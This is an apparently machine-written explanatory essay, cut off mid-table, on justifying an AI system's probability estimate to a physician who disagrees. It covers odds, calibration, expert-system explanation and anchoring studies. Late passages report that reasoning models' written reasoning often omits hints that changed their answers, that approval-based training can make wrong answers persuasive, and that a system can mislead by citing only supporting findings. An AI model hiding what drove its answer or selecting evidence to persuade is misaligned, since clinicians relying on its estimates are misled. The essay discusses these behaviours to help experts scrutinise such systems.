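# Justifying an AI system's probability estimates to a human expert who disagrees

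## When a machine and an expert give different probabilities

An AI system can estimate the probability that, for example, a tumour is malignant or a borrower will default. A human expert may give a very different figure for the same case. Justifying the system's estimate means giving the expert reasons to think it is right. Work on this problem draws on probability theory, research into explanation and argument, and experiments on how people change their minds.

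In a hypothetical case, an AI system estimates an 80% chance that a hospital patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The physician in charge estimates 20%, and somebody has to decide whether to treat.

### What the two numbers claim

The patient either has a clot or does not, so the system's estimate of 80% describes the evidence. Of all the patients for whom the system gives that figure, about 80 in 100 should turn out to have a clot. The physician's 20% is the expected rate in a different group, the patients whose cases look to this physician like this one. Since the physician and the system may have different information, their estimates can differ without either having made a mistake.

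The arithmetic is easier in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so the system's odds are sixteen times the physician's. Odds are a better guide than percentages to how much evidence separates two opinions. Going from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds by only 1.04, which very weak evidence could justify, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them.

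Bayes' rule gives the change in the odds that a new fact should produce:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the fact is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain disease, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the people who have it and 10% of those who don't. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 9, which multiplies the odds to 9 to 9 and raises the probability to 50%. A second positive test with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the probability to 80%, but only if the tests are independent, meaning that among people with the disease, and among people without it, one result doesn't help predict the other. If both tests react to the same protein, multiplying the ratios counts one piece of evidence twice. Statisticians often work with the logarithm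 of the likelihood ratio, called the weight of evidence, because the weights of independent pieces of evidence add up.

So a sixteenfold difference between physician and system must come from different starting odds, different likelihood ratios, or findings that only one of them has, and tracing the source is a separate task.

### Calibration, and why one scan settles little

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To check it, an evaluator groups past estimates by stated probability (everything near 10%, everything near 20% and so on) and counts how often the claims in each group came true. A reliability diagram plots those frequencies against the stated probabilities, and for a well-calibrated source the points lie close to the diagonal. The check needs many estimates because chance also affects the frequencies. With 100 estimates of 80%, chance alone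 will typically move the observed frequency by about four percentage points. With only ten, it would be unremarkable for anywhere from six to all ten of the claims to come true.

If a scan now finds a clot, that is weak evidence for trusting the system's estimates over the physician's. A clot is four times as probable on the system's figure as on the physician's, so finding one favours the system by 4 to 1. But the physician can fairly answer that they expected one in five such patients to have a clot. Several such cases could provide much stronger evidence. If the physician and system had given these same two probabilities for each of ten unrelated patients, and eight had clots, the record would favour the system's figure by 4,096 to 1.

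Good overall calibration supports the system's 80% less than it seems to. A system could give 80% to 1,000 patients, of whom 800 had clots. The physician might have given a similar figure for 950 of them, of whom 790 had clots, and 20% for the other 50, of whom ten had clots. The system would be perfectly calibrated overall, but the physician's figure would be the right one for the patients they disagreed about. The relevant evidence is therefore the outcomes of past cases in which the system and the physician disagreed, and there may well be no record of them.

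### Where a system's number comes from

The reasons a system can give for its estimate depend on how it produced that estimate. *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2024) describes a small classifier, a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones. This classifier is a decision tree that predicts coronary heart disease, built from 2,279 records of a population health study. The tree splits people into groups by age, cholesterol ratio and daily alcohol intake, and bases each person's prediction on the past cases in their group. The reasons it can give are the splits that led to the person's group and the number of people in that group.

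The number of people in a group affects how precise its estimate is. One of the tree's "low risk" groups holds 1,519 people and another holds 19, but the 92% accuracy figure is for the whole tree and doesn't distinguish between them. If one person in ten had fallen ill in each group, the standard error on that frequency would be under one percentage point in the large group and about seven in the small one. Sivaprasad and Reiter point out that a patient also can't see from the path through the tree what would change the prediction. Large neural networks are even harder to explain because they spread the calculation over millions of learned numbers and leave no readable path.

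A Bayesian network's reasons are easier to inspect. The network is a diagram of diseases and findings, with arrows showing which depend on which and a table of conditional probabilities for each. A program applies Bayes' rule across the whole network. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes the building of Pathfinder, a network that helped pathologists distinguish more than 60 lymph node diseases using more than 100 findings. An early version repeated the double-counting error by treating all findings as independent given the disease. Heckerman and the expert pathologist then spent about 40 hours mapping the dependencies, and a method of grouping diseases cut the number of probabilities the pathologist had to supply from 75,000 to 14,000. Heckerman judged the gain in diagnostic accuracy well worth the extra effort. A physician who doubts such a network's answer can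 look up the figure behind it and dispute that figure, which is still only a pathologist's considered opinion.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, generate text piece by piece, using learned probabilities of what comes next. When a user asks for the chance of a clot, the model may write "80%", but it generates that figure the same way as any other text, not necessarily from a table of frequencies. One can also read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes", or ask the question fifty times and count the answers, and the three methods can give different results. The model will write fluent reasons for its number on request, but those reasons may have had nothing to do with how it produced the number.

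The evidence on whether to trust these stated figures is discouraging, though some of it is old. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's answer probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions were well calibrated before the further training that made it a usable assistant, and clearly less so afterwards. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues had leading models of the time state a confidence with each answer to very hard academic questions. The models got most questions wrong while usually stating high confidence, with calibration errors above 70 percentage points. The exam includes only questions that earlier models failed, so the result overstates the problem for ordinary questions, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

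Rao and colleagues at Harvard Medical School found that language models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at the differential, the list of diseases that could still explain the symptoms, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). The study measured accuracy, not calibration. But the probabilities of competing diagnoses must add up to 100%, so a model that overlooks a plausible diagnosis will tend to overestimate the others. An "80%" from a language model probably deserves little weight on its own until someone has checked that model's probabilities on that kind of case.

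### Why neither side should win by default

A system can be poorly calibrated and still very accurate, and these systems have become very accurate. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses by asking questions and ordering tests. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) had described an earlier version of the design in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise in which a doctor or a program starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A language model with the full case file, the "gatekeeper", reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it, and makes up a plausible result if the published case has none. The doctor or program then commits to one diagnosis, which another model marks using a scoring guide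 that physicians wrote.

MAI-DxO has a single language model play five physicians. One ranks the three most likely diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding, one picks the tests that best separate them, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two monitor costs and check the output. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The underlying model alone settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered brain imaging, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The five simulated physicians asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

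In the *Science* version, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases correctly, against 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency department records, it scored 80.3% against 46.8%. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports both comparisons. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the physicians scored 22% on the journal cases without references. A physician who overrode the system at every disagreement would have rejected many correct diagnoses.

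The physicians were generalists working alone, who in practice would send many such patients to a specialist, so the study does not show the system beating the relevant expert. It also used simulated cases, and a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston is only planned. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms, because nobody in the journal cases was healthy. That gap is serious for a probability estimate. Suppose half the patients in a system's training data had a disease, and a set of findings correctly indicated an 80% probability of it. In a ward where only one patient in ten has the disease, the same findings justify odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%.

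In studies of real cases, sometimes the AI does better and sometimes the expert does. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) describes another 2026 study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. One of the researchers, Rodman, acknowledged in NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone a month into a hospital stay. In July 2026, LaGrego's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reported that an AI model beat less experienced clinicians but did not match expert dermatologists.

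Experts also know things that the system was never given. The heart disease data that Sivaprasad and Reiter used contain no genetic information, so the tree cannot account for a patient's family history. They also looked at feedback from 44 users of an online tool that predicts the success of fertility treatment using British data from 1999 to 2008. Patients most often asked whether the prediction still applied to them, given some fact about themselves that they could not enter into the tool. Its model lacks body mass index and smoking, for instance, both of which affect fertility. A physician could reasonably ask the same question about the 80% estimate.

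Always deferring to the system or always overriding it would waste either the expert's knowledge or the system's accuracy. The aim is what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's estimate when it is better than one's own and rejecting it when it is worse. The expert can't tell which estimate is better from the system's number alone.

Physicians wanted reasons from machines well before language models existed. When Teach and Shortliffe surveyed physicians for a 1981 paper, the ability to explain its advice came first among the things they wanted from a consulting program. Mycin, a program that Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections, used several hundred if-then rules and attached "certainty factors" to its conclusions instead of probabilities. In the foreword to Heckerman's book, Shortliffe recalls that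 researchers of the time considered probability theory but tended to abandon it, partly because so many conditional probabilities seemed impractical to collect and compute with. Rules were also easier to explain, because the program could print them. A physician could type WHY to see which rule had prompted a question, or HOW to see which rules had led to a conclusion. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes the first generation of explainable systems as largely an effort to put a program's goals and strategies into words. Mycin's printed rules showed how it had reached its advice, but physicians still had to judge for themselves whether the rules were medically sound.

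## Deciding what the expert is owed: an explanation or a justification

Mycin's printed rules explained its advice. A physician who doubts the advice needs a justification, a reason to think that the advice is right. Biran and Cotton (2017) separated the two in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, and Miller (2018) adopted their definition in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Under that definition, a justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe the process that led to it. One text can both explain and justify. If a careful colleague reports the reasoning that led to a diagnosis, that report is usually also the best argument for the diagnosis. A text from an AI system is more likely to do only one of the two.

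### Each without the other

Suppose the 80% estimate of a blood clot comes from a neural network. Its developers could give the physician a complete record of the calculation, including every input and multiplication. The physician could check all the arithmetic, find no mistake, and still have no reason to believe that 80 in 100 such patients have clots, because the arithmetic would be just as correct if the developers had trained the network on mislabelled scans.

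A shorter explanation can fail in the same way. A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would alter the output, for example that the network would have classed the patient as low risk if their heart rate had been slightly lower. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues showed in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) that such a statement can be true of the model and have no basis in any real case. They trained a simple classifier of three decision trees on an artificial dataset, and it was 98% accurate on held-out data. But near one of the points they were explaining, it assigned a small region to the other class, although no training example of that class lay inside the region. They count a counterfactual as justified only if it can be changed continuously into a real, correctly classified training case without the classification changing on the way. On several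 datasets they found a high risk of unjustified counterfactuals, and most existing methods did not screen them out.

Understanding a system can be a reason to trust it less. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, transparent program that ranks patients for organ transplants by sensible criteria, except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody should accept its rankings, because everybody can see that they depend partly on something irrelevant.

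A justification can also support an estimate without explaining how the system reached it. Suppose one in ten patients with these symptoms has a clot, which is odds of 1 to 9. The patient has recently had an operation, has a swollen calf and is low on oxygen, and these findings have likelihood ratios of, say, 3, 3 and 4. If the findings are independent, they multiply the odds by 36, to 4 to 1, or 80%. The physician can check each step against the chart and the medical literature. Yet the network may have used none of the three findings, and produced 80% because somebody had already ordered a scan and patients with scan orders had clots more often in its training data. The medical argument would still justify the estimate, because it doesn't depend on how the network produced it.

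Miller notes that the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it can have different goals. If the goal is to win trust, Miller writes, a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better, at least when the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. That is a poor policy when an expert disagrees with the system, because nobody yet knows which side is right.

### Reasons in early expert systems

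*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes the problem in a much simpler program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which researchers at MIT developed in the 1970s. The program recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one, and it could translate its own code into English. When a user asked how it had allowed for a patient's underactive thyroid, it printed that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another, set the "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added the condition to a third list. Every line was accurate, but most of the printout was bookkeeping. It didn't state plainly that the program was going to lower the dose, and it didn't explain why a thyroid problem called for that.

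In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout could explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the program could not. Its programmers had known the reasons for its rules but didn't need to put them in the code, because the program could follow the rules without them, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

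Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the dosing program and recorded how it did so. It started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke that into smaller goals, using two stores of medical knowledge. One held causal facts. For instance, low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat. The other held principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug to patients with a finding that can cause the same danger as the drug. XPLAIN matched this principle against the causal facts to produce the rule that low potassium calls for a lower dose. When a physician asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN looked up the principle behind the rule and printed the chain of causes. When the physician then asked why it needed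 the calcium level, it gave a shorter answer that pointed out the parallel with potassium.

XPLAIN's justifications were also faithful, meaning that the reasons it printed were the ones that had produced the rule. That depended on a hand-built store of medical knowledge, and a network that learns patterns from data leaves no such record. The printed reasons also support only the direction of a change. They show why low potassium calls for less digitalis but not how much less, and when a physician and a system disagree because one estimates 20% and the other 80%, they disagree mostly about the size of each effect.

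Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, dropped the requirement that an explanation follow the program's own reasoning. They argued that existing explanations were little more than traces of that reasoning, which suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it. A good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning and add information. In their approach, the expert system solves the problem, and a separate program then finds a route from the facts of the case to the conclusion. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls this route the line of explanation and distinguishes it from the line of reasoning, which the expert system followed. If the system's own method is too complicated for a user, the explanation can follow an easier one.

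Wick defends this by comparing it to what human experts do. They can't recall many of the details of how they solved a problem, so when somebody asks, they fill the gaps with other things they know, including textbook material. Wick suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. That seems a fair description of how specialists talk, but it is also how people rationalise. Swartout had already pointed out that when programmers write explanations in advance, somebody can later change the code without changing the text, which then no longer describes what the program does. A reconstructed argument can stop matching the code in the same way.

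Still, a failed attempt at reconstruction is informative. Wick notes that trying to justify rules a system has learned from experience may reveal exceptions the system had missed. If a program with good medical knowledge can't build a respectable case for a clot from the patient's chart, that is a reason to doubt the 80%. Reconstruction can also be selective. Kühn and Birk's *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* describes a manufacturing tool that reconstructs reasons only for the parts of a plan the user questions, which is roughly what a busy specialist would want.

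In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested which kinds of explanation experts find convincing. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system. The system offered three types of explanation, based on a theoretical model of argument: traces of the steps from data to conclusion, justifications giving the rationale behind a step, and descriptions of the overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify.

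Twenty people is a small sample for ranking three types of explanation. The experiment also measured whether the auditors came to accept the system's conclusions, so persuading them of a false one would count as a success. This matters most in the fields Ye and Johnson had in mind, where mistakes are hard to discover. The better test is whether justifications help people tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Biran and McKeown (2017) found in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* that theirs did.

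### Justifying the estimate or justifying reliance on the system

Developers could also defend the 80% by pointing to the system's track record, without mentioning the patient's findings. People accept many things on this basis. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol. Nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, but clinical trials and trustworthy regulators have been enough for doctors to recommend it for decades.

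In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe how developers estimate a machine learning model's error rate in practice by testing it on data kept out of its training. If the test set is large enough and future cases come from the same distribution, the estimate is reliable no matter how opaque the model is. Huang and Grote reserve "justification" for general arguments like this, about whether to use a model on a whole population. They treat challenges to a single decision separately, and the burden of proof also differs. Developers have to show that the model is reliable, while the person affected by a decision has to find the error in it.

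A track record can settle a disagreement in which the physician and the system have the same information but weigh it differently. Suppose that in 200 past cases the system gave about 80% and the physician about 20%, and that 130 of those patients had clots. The best estimate for the next such patient is then about 65%, and the physician can adopt it without knowing why the system came closer. If the system's advantage comes from thousands of faint patterns, too many to fit on a page, no argument about individual findings will settle the disagreement. The track record may still not satisfy the physician because, according to Miller, people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation unless it comes with an underlying cause.

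But relying on the record assumes that today's patient is typical of that group. Suppose the patient has been taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots, for months, and that among the 200 disputed cases such use was five times as common in patients without a clot as in patients with one. The odds of a clot then fall from 13:7 to 13:35, a probability of about 27%. Only a discussion of this patient's evidence would reveal that, or a mistyped blood result. For a question unlike any the system has answered before, there is no relevant record.

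A good record can also mislead about the whole group. Huang and Grote note that models often do very well in testing but fail in use, because the population has changed or because the model exploited confounding information. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, discusses a system that links asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A model that rates asthmatics as low risk could therefore have an excellent record on past patients and still be dangerous to use for deciding who can safely go without that treatment. The record may also concern the wrong quantity. Huang and Grote mention that health costs are used as a stand-in for health needs, and a model could predict costs very accurately while underestimating the needs of people who get little care.

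### Whether a justification has to be faithful

A physician who knew that the pneumonia model relied on asthma could spot the mistake. A justification written separately from the model might correctly cite the patient's age and blood pressure but never mention asthma. This is a good reason to want faithful accounts. But if the physician can check every step of an argument, the argument is no worse just because the system reached the same conclusion in a different way.

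Babic and colleagues argue that people are owed a justification. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An American appeals court generally asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons hold up. It doesn't investigate whether the judge was really motivated by something else, such as a bias towards the police. Babic and colleagues argue that complex AI systems can't supply motivating reasons, even with popular explanation tools. One such tool, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case. The simple model may match the complex one there and nowhere else, as a straight line can touch a curve at one point. Normative reasons are available, and Babic and colleagues think those are what people are entitled to.

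The court analogy is less reassuring than it looks because a physician reading a system's justification lacks the help that an appeals court has. The court works from a trial record to which both sides contributed, and the losing side's lawyer can point out what the judge passed over. Babic and colleagues also focus mainly on decisions such as who should get a kidney, where people may agree on the facts but dispute whether the outcome is fair. An estimate of 80% is a claim about evidence, and the system can choose which evidence to present when justifying it.

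An argument can mislead even when every step is true, if the system selects which evidence to cite. Suppose a chart covers 20 independent findings, each present in 60% of patients with a clot and 20% of patients without one, so that each has a likelihood ratio of 3. The system cites three that are present, and together they seem to multiply the odds of a clot by 27. But if it searched the chart for any three supporting findings, it would succeed with nearly every patient who has a clot and with about 79% of those who don't. Finding three therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. If the other 17 findings are absent, the full chart is overwhelming evidence against a clot. No further fact can overturn a valid mathematical proof from true premises, but omitted findings can overturn a medical argument, so checking its steps is not enough.

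To guard against this, the physician needs the full list of findings, or at least the rule the system used to choose among them. A faithful explanation alone wouldn't be enough, because if the system had based its estimate on those three findings and ignored the other 17, citing the three would faithfully describe bad reasoning.

Zerilli argues that an explanation of an AI system may be incomplete and idealised, provided that it is brief enough to understand and lets people predict what the system will do in other cases. Nobody can follow a large neural network in complete detail, but nobody can follow a brain that way either, and people still judge one another's decisions from a few stated reasons. Residents assessing a council's vote to limit building heights, for example, want to know the two or three considerations that swayed the majority. One tool for predicting reoffending used 137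 variables, yet researchers could predict its output from a person's age and number of previous convictions. A network that distinguished wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background of the photographs, and knowing this is enough to show that its classifications were unjustified, even though it is an incomplete account of the network.

The physician could apply this prediction test to the clot estimate. If the swollen calf is a stated reason for the 80%, removing the swelling from the input should normally lower the estimate. If the estimate stays at 80%, the swelling probably had little effect on it.

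Zerilli also assumes that the system acts in good faith. The argument is about supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and which Zerilli considers too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. Good faith is harder to assume of language models, which write their reasons as text and are trained partly on human approval. Such training can make wrong answers more convincing.

A physician shouldn't assume that a reasoning model's written steps include everything that affected its estimate, even though the model writes them before it answers and they can influence the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7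 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so the omission rate may well be different for a current model working through a long diagnosis.

Babic and colleagues warn that people become more disillusioned with a system when they learn that an explanation it gave them was unfaithful. A system that offers a reconstructed medical argument should therefore present it as an argument for the estimate, without implying that it describes how the system calculated the estimate.

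A faithful account of how the system reached its estimate matters more when the argument leaves more of the disagreement unresolved. The physician puts the odds at 1 to 4 and the system puts them at 4 to 1, a difference of a factor of 16. If the physician checks the cited findings against the whole chart and agrees that they justify 4 to 1, how the system reached its estimate no longer matters. If the findings justify only even odds, they account for a factor of 4, and accepting the remaining factor of 4 means relying on the system. For that, the physician needs the system's record in comparable cases and some faithful account of what drove the estimate. If the scan order drove it, and the physician ordered the scan, the estimate only reflects the suspicion the physician already had.

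## Finding where the two estimates part

Before debating whether the probability is 20% or 80%, the physician and the system should check that they are estimating the same thing. Each should then record an estimate, with reasons, before seeing the other's. They can then work out how much of the sixteenfold difference in their odds comes from their starting odds, how much from findings that only one of them has, and how much from how they interpret the findings they share.

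### Making sure it is the same question

"A clot" could mean one that a scan would show this afternoon or one that somebody diagnoses within a month. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 visits to US veterans' emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Emergency staff diagnosed a pulmonary embolism during 0.23% of the visits, but 1.1% of the patients had that diagnosis within 30 days. Two people who agree on every fact about these patients could therefore give probabilities that differ nearly fivefold, because one means a diagnosis during the visit and the other means a diagnosis within 30 days.

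A system's output may not be a probability. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave veterinary radiologists an AI tool that attached a confidence score to each possible finding in a dog's X-ray, and warned them that the scores might not match real frequencies. In their data, a finding counted as present only if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image reported it, so a radiologist who spotted something most of them had missed would be judged wrong.

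It helps to word the claim so that a third person could later mark it true or false, for example "a CT scan within 24 hours would show a clot in the lung". The physician's and the system's estimates should also date from the same moment, since one made before the blood tests came back doesn't account for their results.

### Getting the expert's estimate first

If the physician sees the 80% before forming an opinion, their own estimate may drift towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the excessive pull of an early piece of information on later judgements. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* points out that even random numbers can shift people's estimates.

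Ly and colleagues looked for anchoring in their clot data. All the patients had heart failure, but the nurse's note of the reason for the visit mentioned it in only 4.1% of visits. Physicians tested 8.8% of those patients for a clot, compared with 13.4% of the others, after adjustment for recorded differences between the groups. Yet about the same share of each group were found to have a clot within 30 days. The note may not have been the cause, because patients who told the nurse that their heart failure was troubling them may have told the physician too. Either way, an early suggestion seems to have influenced the physicians without giving them any information about the risk of a clot.

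An AI system's estimates measurably influence those of specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final one nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Experts gave up a correct assessment for an incorrect AI one at a rate of about 7%. Rosbach and colleagues call the overall effect anchoring, but they also cite the view that moving about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, so experts who did this may have been sensible. Measuring how far they moved required a record of their earlier estimates.

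Experts who are asked for their own view first may then give the AI's too little weight. In the X-ray study, 11 radiologists saw the AI's results at once and eight saw them only after entering a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The first group also agreed more with the AI when it was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly differed, at 91% and 90%. After seeing the AI's results, the second group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. That was probably too few, since the AI alone was more accurate than they were, at 94%.

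Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found something similar with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for discussing diagnoses. Physicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% if they saw it second, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. So these experiments don't show that asking the expert first leads to better decisions. The reason to ask first here is that a physician whose estimate has already moved from 20% to 50% can no longer say exactly where they and the system differed.

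The system's estimate needs the same protection. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when it went second. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect on 61 published hospital cases with 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model received a clinician's reasoning and was told to do its own analysis anyway. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models' lists included it an average of 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Newer models may be even less affected, but it is easy to store the system's estimate and its reasons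 before it reads the physician's.

### Asking for the parts of an estimate

A physician's estimate of "20%" combines several judgments, and identifying them takes some method. Heckerman's method for building Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, is a good example because it replaces hard questions with easier ones. A pathologist compared two similar diseases at a time, considering which findings would tell them apart and which findings depended on one another. Then, for each finding, the pathologist grouped the diseases in which it was equally likely and gave one set of probabilities per group.

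If a probability was still hard to judge, Heckerman used a technique called "extending the conversation", which brings in another feature that the probability depends on. For instance, the colour of the material inside certain large cells depends on what kind of cells they are. The pathologist estimated how often each kind occurs in a disease, and then how often each kind has a given colour. The program did the averaging, which people do badly in their heads.

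Heckerman tested the result on 53 cases. The pathologist rated from 0 to 10 how well each answer matched their own beliefs, without knowing which version had produced it. The new version averaged 8.94, and the older one, which treated all findings as independent given the disease, averaged 7.99. The new version scored more than 1.5 points higher in 12 cases, and its treatment of dependent findings contributed to the higher score in eight of them. In five of those eight, it helped only because the pathologist had supplied better numbers when answering the easier questions. The same pathologist supplied the probabilities and rated the answers, so the ratings are weak evidence that the diagnoses were right. They are better evidence that the method captured the expert's beliefs, which a system needs to represent when a physician disagrees with it.

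For one patient, the system needs to ask only a few questions. Suppose the physician's main finding is a fast pulse. The system can ask how many of 100 patients like this one the physician would expect to have a clot before knowing their pulse. It can then ask how many of 100 patients with a clot would have a fast pulse, and how many of 100 without a clot would. If the physician answers 11, 60 and 30, the starting odds are about 1 to 8 and the likelihood ratio is 2. Together they give odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, which matches the physician's estimate. If the answers had given 5% or 50% instead, the physician would be relying on something they hadn't mentioned.

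An answer of "never" needs a follow-up question, because a probability of zero means that a single finding can rule out a disease whatever the other findings are. Pathfinder's expert at first put the probability of certain cell clusters at zero in most of the diseases. While evaluating the program, the expert noticed small numbers of the clusters in unexpected places, and later supplied better figures.

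### Adding up the evidence

Likelihood ratios multiply, which makes it awkward to say how much of a disagreement each one accounts for. The weight of evidence gets round this. The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878, and the statistician I. J. Good popularised it from 1950 onwards. The weight that a finding A gives to the claim that there is a clot is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

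weight of A = log [ P(A if clot) ÷ P(A if no clot) ]

By Bayes' rule, A raises the logarithm of the odds by this amount. The weight is positive if A supports the claim and negative if A counts against it.

To see why weights add, take a second finding, B. The probability that a patient with a clot has both findings is

P(A and B if clot) = P(A if clot) × P(B if clot and A)

and the same rule holds for patients without a clot. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio for the pair, which is the ratio for A times the ratio for B among patients who have A. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. If A and B are independent, knowing A makes no difference to the ratio for B, and the separate weights add up to the weight of the pair. With logarithms to base 2, each unit of weight is one doubling of the odds, so a likelihood ratio of 4 has a weight of 2.

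Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, used these weights to explain classifiers' outputs. People usually explain by contrasting one possibility with another, in small steps, so the method eliminates alternatives in stages. If a classifier has labelled a patient as having flu, the explanation might first give the evidence for a viral disease over a bacterial one, then the evidence for flu over other viral diseases. Each step shows the starting odds, the weight of each finding or group of related findings, and the total. Many other explanation tools show only how much each input contributed to the final probability, which mixes the starting odds with the evidence.

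Many classifiers don't calculate the probabilities the method needs. For these, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate the probabilities with a second model, which they fit to the classifier's predictions rather than the true labels. The resulting weights show how strongly a finding is associated with the classifier's verdict of flu, which may differ from how strongly it is associated with flu itself. The weights therefore explain the verdict, but justifying it would require weights estimated from confirmed diagnoses.

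The method can also leave out small weights to keep the display short. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues mention a cut-off of 2, which Good suggested. If the logarithms are natural, a weight of 2 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 7.4. The display would then omit two findings with ratios of 4, even though together they multiply the odds by 16.

In their user study, ten people who worked with machine learning took a tutorial of about 40 minutes and then used the tool to answer questions about a program that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven of the ten struggled with prior probabilities, meaning how likely each category was before the program looked at the article. They spent a third of their tutorial time on this, and most of them ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. They could still answer the later questions that depended on priors, perhaps because the tool displayed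 the figures. Two people gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative input value. Seven answered accurately when the tool ruled out the categories step by step.

None of the ten was a medical expert or had an opinion of their own to defend, so the study doesn't show how a physician would respond to such a display. It does suggest caution about opening with "your prior is too low", since even people who build classifiers found the concept of a prior hard. The system could make the same point with a count, such as "About one in five of the patients we see with this complaint has a clot."

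### The blood-clot disagreement, part by part

Suppose finding A is the fast pulse and finding B is a low oxygen reading from the ambulance crew. The patient was breathing extra oxygen on arrival, so the hospital's readings look normal, and the physician hasn't seen the ambulance record. For now, we treat the two findings as independent. The figures are invented.

| | System | Physician | Factor between them | Doublings |
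|---|---|---|---|---|
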